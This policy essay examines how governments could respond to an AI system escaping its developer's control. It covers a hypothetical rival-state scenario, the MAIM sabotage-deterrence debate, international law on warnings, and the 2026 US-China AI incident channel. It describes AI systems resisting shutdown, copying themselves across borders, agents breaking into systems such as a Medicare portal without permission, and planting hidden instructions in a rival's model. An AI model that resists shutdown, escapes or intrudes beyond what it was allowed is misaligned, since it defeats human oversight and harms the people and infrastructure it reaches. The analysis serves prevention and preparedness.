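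*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* offers a possible threshold for an emergency. It defines an AI catastrophe as harm comparable to a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. This is consistent with both the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law, Senate Bill 53. American and Chinese officials might therefore agree fairly easily on how much harm amounts to an emergency. But if they waited for that harm to happen, they could miss the best chance to contain a system that was spreading quietly.

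For some time, people have been urging governments to plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the US government's readiness for three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control, and drew on planning for terrorism and pandemics. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observed that American leaders could often foresee the broad trends behind a crisis but failed to plan for the hardest forms it might take.

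Besides China's emergency plan and the American AI Action Plan, there have been exercises involving several governments, although mostly on other kinds of AI emergency. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to the subject, in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. They then saw signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed AGI.

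The most informative recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. Then another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials had to respond to misuse, so the exercises did not test whether they could stop a system that nobody controlled.

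Their difficulties would probably arise in a loss of control too. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had funded, because this meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. A rival's government could hesitate for the same reasons while its neighbours waited for it to switch a system off.

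Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed plan in advance, and Generous and colleagues add that governments should set up dedicated teams and put resources in place. They also want researchers to study rogue AI on a machine with no outside connection. These preparations would save time, but a team would still need permission to enter another country's data centre.

### A rival that refuses help

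Suppose a developer in country B loses control of an AI system running in three data centres there. Country A is B's rival. B's government refuses outside help because it doesn't want foreign engineers to see its most advanced AI. The table shows A's decisions over the first day of this invented case.

| Hour | What A learns | What A can do without B | What needs B's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intruders have entered hospital and port networks from B | Isolate the networks and switch to manual working | Tracing the attack inside B |
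| 2 | B denies ordering an attack and gives no details | Block traffic from the suspected data centres and warn other countries | Reading the developer's records |
| 5 | The system is renting computers from a cloud company in A | Close the accounts and preserve the evidence | Learning what other accounts it has |
| 8 | B admits that an AI system is resisting shutdown | Keep a team of engineers ready | Sending the team in |
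| 12 | Country C has found a copy on its own territory | Help C remove it, if C agrees | Learning where B thinks other copies are |
| 18 | B won't cut the power because its hospitals use the same data centres | Block more traffic or consider a strike | Moving the hospitals' systems and cutting the power |
| 24 | B says that it has cut the power and the crisis is over | Decide whether to restore traffic | Checking that no copies remain |

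A can make most of the early decisions alone. At hour 5 it can even close the system's cloud accounts, because the cloud company has to obey A's laws. A could not have done this if the system had rented computers only in B.

From hour 8 the most effective actions all depend on B. Its officials could stop the system in the three data centres by cutting the power, but this would put patients at risk because hospitals use the same computers. A may be able to make that choice easier by offering the hospitals computers elsewhere. B might accept this more readily than a team of foreign engineers, since nobody from A would have to enter the data centres.

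A strike is the only way for A to stop the system inside B without B's consent. It could end the crisis only if A had found every data centre involved and the system had not left them. Waiting for more evidence makes A more confident about where the system is, but also gives the system more time to escape. The figures below are invented to illustrate this trade-off, and they treat the two conditions as independent.

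| Hour | Chance that A has found the right sites | Chance that the system is still confined to them | Chance that a strike could end the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 11 | 80% | 30% | 24% |

Even at the best of these times, A would be risking a war for little better than a one-in-three chance of success, assuming that the strike destroyed all its targets. The copy found in C at hour 12 further weakens the case for a strike, because it shows that the system can already run elsewhere. By hour 18, a strike would also hit data centres that A knows B's hospitals depend on.

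At hour 24, A can't tell whether B has removed the system. A can keep blocking B's traffic, which harms businesses in both countries, or restore it and risk another outbreak. But A can now use the block to bargain, by offering to reconnect once B hands over the developer's records and lets inspectors check the data centres. B can meet those conditions whether or not it was to blame. If B refuses, A can keep its own links closed, but traffic from B could still arrive through any third country that had reopened its links, so A would need other countries to keep their links to B closed too.

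## Should states threaten or sabotage a rival's unsafe AI project?

States usually should not threaten or sabotage a rival's unsafe AI project if their aim is to prevent a loss of control. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project, but it could also cause an accident, and the threat of it gives laboratories a reason to hide their problems. The best-known proposal for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in March 2025.

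### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states whether or not it goes to plan. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate them. If it loses control, the system itself could destroy them.
2. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before the rival finishes it.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the laboratory, secretly spoil its training runs, hack its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.
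4. Every government knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for superintelligence.

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both therefore had a reason not to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it requires states to be ready to strike first.

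Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to behave this way anyway, and want governments to make the resulting balance more stable. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument in Time, they call on the United States to clarify its position on rivals' destabilising projects. A government could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

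### Two fears that call for different remedies

The first step of the argument combines two fears, that the rival will succeed and that it will lose control of its AI. Either might lead a government to consider sabotage, but they have different triggers and remedies.

| | Fear of domination | Fear of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Which project is dangerous? | One that is pulling far ahead | Any sufficiently capable one with weak safeguards, even if it is behind |
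| What would calm the fear? | A smaller lead, or believable limits on how the rival will use its AI | Evidence that the developer can contain and stop the system |
| What would not help? | Better control of the AI | A promise not to attack anyone |

If a rival proved it had perfect control of its AI, other states would no longer fear loss of control, but they might fear domination more, because a reliable system is a better weapon. Catching up with the rival can also protect a state from domination, but it adds a second project that could escape control.

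Fear of domination may be a weaker reason for sabotage than it looks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on how dangerous an AI race would be. James Fearon argues in it that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because it could never fully test a plan to destroy all the other side's weapons at once, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons around. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to attack each other's projects out of fear of conquest. But his argument gives no reason to worry less about a rogue AI, which nuclear retaliation might not deter. Countries without nuclear weapons would still have reason to fear domination.

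Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to a rule based purely on loss of control. A comment on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes him as saying that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international moratorium. Building a large cluster of AI processors outside the agreement would be grounds for a strike, regardless of who is ahead. The commenter thinks this is not very different from MAIM's escalation, but Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that many states have already agreed to stop. A state that bombed a rival's data centre while expanding its own would have a much weaker claim to be protecting everyone.

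### Can outsiders see a dangerous project?

Threats of sabotage can restrain a rival only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing what it is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

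Arnold adds that progress may come in rapid bursts and that many laboratories, some working at several sites, may contribute to it. A government could miss a breakthrough. It could also wrongly assume that a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service is trying to build superintelligence, and that mistake could start a needless conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They wanted states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and suggested that AI-assisted verification could help in the distant future if development became less centralised. Arnold replies that such tools may arrive too late. Delaney is more optimistic because he thinks the move to superintelligence would probably take months or years, and that American companies' security is too weak to keep China from following their work. He also notes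 that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they could watch the right laboratory and still underestimate its work.

Observation is even harder when the worry is loss of control. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is but not whether anyone inside is monitoring the agents. Even very good spies can find out only what a laboratory has recorded, and OpenAI itself did not know for weeks that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. A foreign intelligence service would have had little chance of noticing in time.

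### Where would the red line be?

In a March 2025 critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued that states would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Mazarr has since argued that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. A state watching for one decisive moment might never see it, or might repeatedly think it had come. The RAND critics warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

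A developer could also exploit the lack of a clear threshold by adding computing power in steps too small to seem to justify a war. Even AI's ability to improve its own successors, perhaps the most natural red line, develops gradually.

Delaney reviews objections from people at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and his own organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, along with a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Delaney gives two answers to the red-line problem. First, a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew no member would ever shoot. Second, a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone considers missiles.

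Both answers are reasonable when a government is deciding how far to push, but they are less convincing for accidents, because nobody decides to lose control. A threat can only influence earlier choices, such as whether to run a powerful agent with some safeguards off, so a useful red line would have to concern those choices. For example, a government might object to a rival running agents above a certain level of hacking skill without monitoring them. The rival could comply without giving up its project, so this demand would be easier to accept than "stop building superintelligence", but outsiders would find compliance much harder to check.

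### Would sabotage work?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, argues that sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. The RAND critics disagree, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack.

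Delaney's list of possible measures starts with cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, then moves to assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. He expects China to be much less willing to use the measures near the end of the list. A determined developer could survive the milder measures by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. But that would take time and money, and advanced computing is still concentrated enough to be a fairly easy target. A saboteur might also plant hidden instructions in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use the model for anything important.

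These disagreements are partly about what sabotage is supposed to achieve. Stopping a whole country from building superintelligence would probably require attacks on a huge number of targets. Stopping one badly controlled system requires far fewer, so it is more feasible, but it also achieves less. The developer can start again unless the attack destroys every copy of the model's weights, and the delay makes anyone safer only if the developer uses it to improve its safeguards.

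### Would stopping be rewarded?

A threat also implies a promise that the rival will be left alone if it stops. If the rival expects an attack anyway, or expects the other side to overtake it during the pause, it may as well continue. This is a serious problem when both states are racing, because each would be asking the other to give up something it won't give up itself.

Delaney thinks a bargain is possible. In his main example, the United States leads and China considers sabotage. If China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If it attacked while racing ahead with its own AI, the United States would be more likely to escalate. The bargain seems easier if China fears loss of control, since it would then have reason to slow its own work too. If it worried only about American domination,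 it might prefer an arrangement that let it catch up.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war

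Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, which he treats as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate. The estimate still shows that MAIM could fail at any of several points, that some of these failures involve a war, and that the threat applies to American laboratories as much as to Chinese ones.

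### Could an attack cause the accident?

Attacking an AI laboratory might weaken the laboratory's control over its AI. An attack could kill or cut off the engineers who could shut a system down, or damage the software that monitors agents. Corrupting a training run could change a model's behaviour in ways that neither side intended. After any serious attack, managers would be tempted to restore operations quickly on replacement computers, with fewer checks than before.

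Milder, covert sabotage is arguably worse in this respect, because it leaves the system running while making it less predictable and its operators less certain about what they are seeing. Destroying a data centre would at least stop everything running there, though copies elsewhere would survive. States are more willing to use covert methods because they seem less likely to start a war.

Suppose a rival's laboratory has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. A successful attack lowers this to 10% by giving the laboratory time to improve its safeguards. A failed attack raises it to 30%, because staff hurry to make up for lost time with damaged equipment. The attack must then succeed more than half the time to reduce the danger at all. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the expected risk is:

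0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

That is only two percentage points lower than before, and even a small chance that the attack started a war could outweigh the gain. The figures are invented, and the case for a more reliable attack would be stronger. But the saboteur would have to know a great deal about the laboratory to be confident that an attack would make it safer.

### Fear of attack encourages secrecy

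A laboratory that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq that it feared would help produce weapons. Iraq then expanded its bomb programme and ran it in secret. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it clearly made the programme harder for outsiders to watch.

AI Frontiers describes how the same could happen with AI. Under MAIM, each state would have strong incentives to keep its work secret and block spying, and might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. States would then find it harder to observe a rival's progress and would be more likely to misjudge it.

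For loss of control, secrecy about failures could do even more harm than secrecy about progress. If foreign governments had threatened to sabotage unsafe projects in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their agents' break-ins would have been evidence for an attack. A Chinese laboratory with a similar problem would have at least as much reason to keep quiet. Other countries would then lose early warnings that could help them protect themselves, and governments would be less likely to report incidents to each other, even if they had a line for doing so.

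MAIM's supporters want to limit secrecy, but some ways of doing so are risky. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise AI companies not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see their work and disable it without using missiles. But a network that saboteurs can enter may also let thieves copy the model weights, so MAIM would require states to give up some of the security that protects their own AI.

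Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to build AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Keeping AI separate from the computers that hospitals use would help even if no state ever threatened sabotage, because a government could cut the AI's power in an emergency without harming patients.

### Safety as a pretext

Nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is completely safe, so a government can always claim that a rival's is dangerous. It might do so because it is losing the race. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state that is behind might gladly accept damage to its own AI sector if the leader's suffered more. According to Delaney, Russia may be even more tempted than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

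Mueller points out that a pre-emptive war, fought because the other side is about to strike, may be legal, whereas a preventive war against a more distant threat usually is not. A government that wanted to attack a rival's laboratory could therefore gain a legal argument by claiming that the laboratory's AI was about to escape. Other states would struggle to check the claim in time, and it might be false. The weapons programmes that the United States cited before it led the invasion of Iraq in 2003 turned out not to exist.

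China and the United States could each already argue that the other's AI projects are unsafe. China could point to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, and the United States could point to the lack of published safety tests in China. These are legitimate reasons for concern, but each country also has a commercial and military interest in slowing the other down.

A government's behaviour gives some clues to its motives. If it is sincerely worried about loss of control, it should be willing to apply the same rules to its own laboratories, say what evidence would satisfy it, and offer help before making threats. Other states should be sceptical if it insists on ending the rival's project while continuing its own. A sincere government might still fail some of these tests. For instance, it might refuse to share a safety method that would also make the rival's AI more capable.

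### Would slowing a rival make the world safer?

Even a perfectly executed attack mainly delays a rival's project, and experts disagree about whether delay would help. Sarah Kreps, writing in a collection with colleagues, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states don't know how capable each other's AI is or what would provoke a response. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A fast and fairly open race could shorten this period, and AGI might later help governments predict how a rival would react to what they do.

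Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the race itself is the danger, because it encourages developers to cut corners. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage also expects AI to make pre-emptive war more likely, because a government might believe it had only weeks to act.

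Neither Kreps's view nor Brundage's gives much support to sabotage. If Kreps is right, sabotage would prolong the most dangerous period and add to the uncertainty. On Brundage's view, it would help only if the delay led to more careful work, and an attack might instead make the rival hurry.

Brundage has the better case on loss of control. Kreps deals mainly with conflict between states, and her argument assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, which a race for military advantage might prevent. More transparency would have helped outsiders learn about the 2026 incidents, which greater speed would probably not have prevented. Kreps's warning about uncertainty still applies to sabotage, because a laboratory that finds its systems damaged may not know whom to blame.

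### Can reassurance replace threats?

If a rival might attack because it fears domination, the leading state could try to reassure it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it has decided not to threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy.

They give two reasons why other governments might not believe such a promise. One is that advanced AI could make the United States so powerful that the usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, would no longer matter. The other is that American leaders and their aims can change, so even a sincere promise might not be kept.

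The United States could respond by making the promise damaging to break, for example by stating it publicly and often. It could go further and make an attack very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. But China is unlikely to be certain of either, and might expect any American lead to be temporary. A modest increase in its confidence in the promise could then be enough to stop it from attacking.

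Hendrycks and Khoja deny that states can trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. They claim only that states should consider restraint alongside other strategies. That seems right, because even imperfect reassurance would be useful, and most ways of providing it would be much less dangerous than sabotage.

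However, reassurance about intentions does little to address loss of control. The American president could sincerely promise never to attack China, and an American laboratory could still lose control of a system that attacked it. Some proposed guarantees would also depend on the AI. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments. This would reassure China only if the models reliably followed their specifications, which current methods cannot ensure. A country would need to show how well it controls its AI, and let others check, to calm fears of an accident. Brundage proposes shared safety standards and independent audits for this purpose.

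Mazarr combines reassurance with self-protection in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind in AI, and make its infrastructure and society better able to withstand AI-related harm. The promise could make laboratories less afraid to admit failures, and resilience would help against accidents as well as attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose resilience as a way to discourage conflict over AI.

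But Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that no rival could disable it. Doing so could also make it harder to contain an AI that had escaped its developer's control. A government that disperses its data centres against sabotage should therefore make sure it can still find and shut down all of them.

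## Can rivals warn and help each other?

Rivals can warn each other about AI accidents, and they can share some safety methods without giving away much capability. The United States and the Soviet Union did both with nuclear technology. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to set up a line for warnings, and international law gives neither a reliable way to make the other use it.

### What do states already owe each other?

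In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes down the Columbia valley into the American state of Washington, where they damaged trees and crops. A private company owned the smelter, but the American government took its complaint to the Canadian government. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing".

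International law now includes a general duty to prevent significant harm to other countries. The standard is due diligence. A government must take reasonable steps, such as making and enforcing safety rules, and must take more care with more dangerous activities, but it doesn't have to guarantee success.

A government that knows of a danger must also warn those at risk. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles that say states should prevent harm to other countries and notify them of an emergency without delay. Governments have never turned the draft into a treaty, and it covers only harm through "physical consequences". It might cover an AI agent wrecking a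 power station, but probably not one copying a ministry's files.

Suppose an agent escapes from a private laboratory in country B and damages hospitals in country A. The law does not normally treat a company's act as the state's own, so A would have to show that B's government failed to take reasonable care, for example by having no rules for testing dangerous agents or never enforcing them. If B's officials knew the agent was loose and didn't warn anyone, A would have a stronger case, much like Britain's against Albania. But if B never required its companies to report escapes, its officials could truthfully say they didn't know.

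Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty on computer networks. In 2015 a UN group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed only to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue for a much broader duty, under which states must already regulate AI that might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely that is. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. On this view, A could complain about B's unregulated laboratories before anything went wrong. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires, and the United States has long denied that it is a general rule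 of law. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life.

### Who could make a state pay?

Even where the law is clear, A would need proof, and the developer holds most of it. Tran describes the same problem for individual victims, who struggle to show what went wrong inside a system they can't examine. They may also have to establish which country's courts and laws apply. Her example is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case had simple facts and only one victim, but it still raised difficult questions about jurisdiction, and he did not go through with it.

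A government with good evidence might have no court that can hear its case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent in advance. Even winning a case may not help much. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

Tran looks at industries that compensate victims without first settling who was at fault. In nuclear power, international agreements make the plant's operator pay even if it was not negligent, and states may cover part of a very large loss. A similar fund for AI could pay a damaged hospital while the two governments were still arguing about blame. Tran does not propose a specific design, because she thinks rival states would find it very hard to agree on binding rules. The Soviet Union had not joined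 the nuclear agreements when Chernobyl exploded, and it paid other countries nothing.

### What changed after Chernobyl?

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a safety test. About 36 hours later the authorities began to evacuate the nearest town, but had still told no other government. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about an accident, officials denied knowing of one. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

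Other countries could have used those hours to hand out iodine tablets, which stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine but work best when taken before exposure or very soon after it. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April, relying on its own radiation measurements.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state that has an accident must immediately notify the countries it may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep sending information about how the release is developing. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours. Under a companion convention, a country can ask others for experts and equipment, and it normally directs their work on its own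 territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and China joined both conventions.

The notification convention has obvious weaknesses. It lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and it sets no penalty for silence. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to hurt anyone. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident at the plant.

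Still, the convention makes it much easier for a willing government to act. Officials know whom to call and what to say, and don't have to decide in the middle of a disaster whether a warning would look like an admission of guilt. Unwilling governments also know that their neighbours can measure radiation for themselves. An AI agent may leave no trace that other countries can detect, so a similar agreement for AI would depend more on honest reporting by developers.

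### How did the United States and China get as far as a channel?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line.

Four people who attended the talks that followed in Geneva in 2024 told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing regarded any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently. In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", but the agreement did not set up a channel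 for warnings. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

This changed when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the model's hacking ability alarmed both governments and that, before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials began to discuss reviving the idea of an emergency line. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes some unofficial preparation, a six-day trip to China in April to discuss loss of control with researchers, officials and companies. It concludes that there was a basis for structured talks but does not report what the Chinese participants said.

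Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. This probably helped, because the Geneva talks had failed over those controls.

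Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced the channel. They also set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

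Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

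### Do the two governments describe the same agreement?

Both governments confirmed in September that they would set up the channel, so this is the best-established part of the record. Their accounts of almost everything related to it differed.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because China was behind, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

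China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

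The American claims were more specific, but officials made them in conversation with journalists. Bessent described to CNBC an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but according to VOA, no written statement after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

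Trump's announcement matters if he meant it, because in September he had been reluctant to accept any new guardrails. But a warning system needs precise terms that both sides have read, and a remark at a press briefing provides none. The two leaders' next chance to agree on terms was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although tariffs and the trade truce were expected to be on the agenda there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

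### What was still missing?

The governments announced the channel without saying when it would start, which incidents would trigger an alert or what information an alert should contain, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent's speech and the accounts from Shenzhen did not provide these details, though the governments may have settled some of them in private. The table compares the channel, as publicly described by late November, with the nuclear agreements of 1986.

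| | Nuclear agreements of 1986 | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect radiological safety in another country | Not defined |
| Content of a warning | Time, place, nature and likely development of the accident | Not defined |
| Staff | A contact point available at all hours | Not announced |
| After the warning | Regular updates, and rules for requesting help | Not defined |
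| Who takes part | Any state that joins | The United States and China |

The trigger for an alert is the hardest of these to settle. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by VOA, suggested that governments might report any autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's version would produce few alerts, and most would come after the damage. Triolo's would catch problems earlier but could overload the channel, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Governments could send routine cases in a weekly list and keep the urgent line for an agent that is still active or has reached critical infrastructure.

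Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. California's law is a start, but it generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified.

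Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that companies had no part in the proposed system. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War set up their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Through it, they inspect one another's plants and share reports of accidents and near misses. AI developers with a similar body could compare records within hours, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did once they knew they shared a problem.

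Officials may not answer a hotline even when it works. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. These would also allow a junior official to answer the phone before leaders had decided how to respond.

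### Would the channel have helped Australia?

If the United States and Australia had had a channel like this in June 2026, when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, the channel would have made no difference unless companies such as OpenAI also had a duty to tell the American government what they found.

Suppose OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours, American officials had passed the warning on within a day, and Australian technical staff had taken four days to confirm the flaw, as they actually did. The official who received the warning would also have told the prime minister's office at once.

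| Stage | Actual days since the breach | Days with this channel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the breach | 54 | 54 |
| OpenAI reports it | 83 | 56 |
| Australian officials see the warning | 84 | 57 |
| The prime minister's office knows | 92 | 57 |
| Staff take the portal offline | 88 | 61 |

With a channel for reporting breaches, the portal would have gone offline 27 days sooner, and ministers would have known 35 days sooner. But the flaw would still have been open for 61 days, because a developer can't report a breach before noticing it. Live monitoring, which helped OpenAI report the later New South Wales hack quickly, could have shortened that time.

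This assumes that the American government would have thought the case worth sharing. The case would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because the breach did no serious harm.

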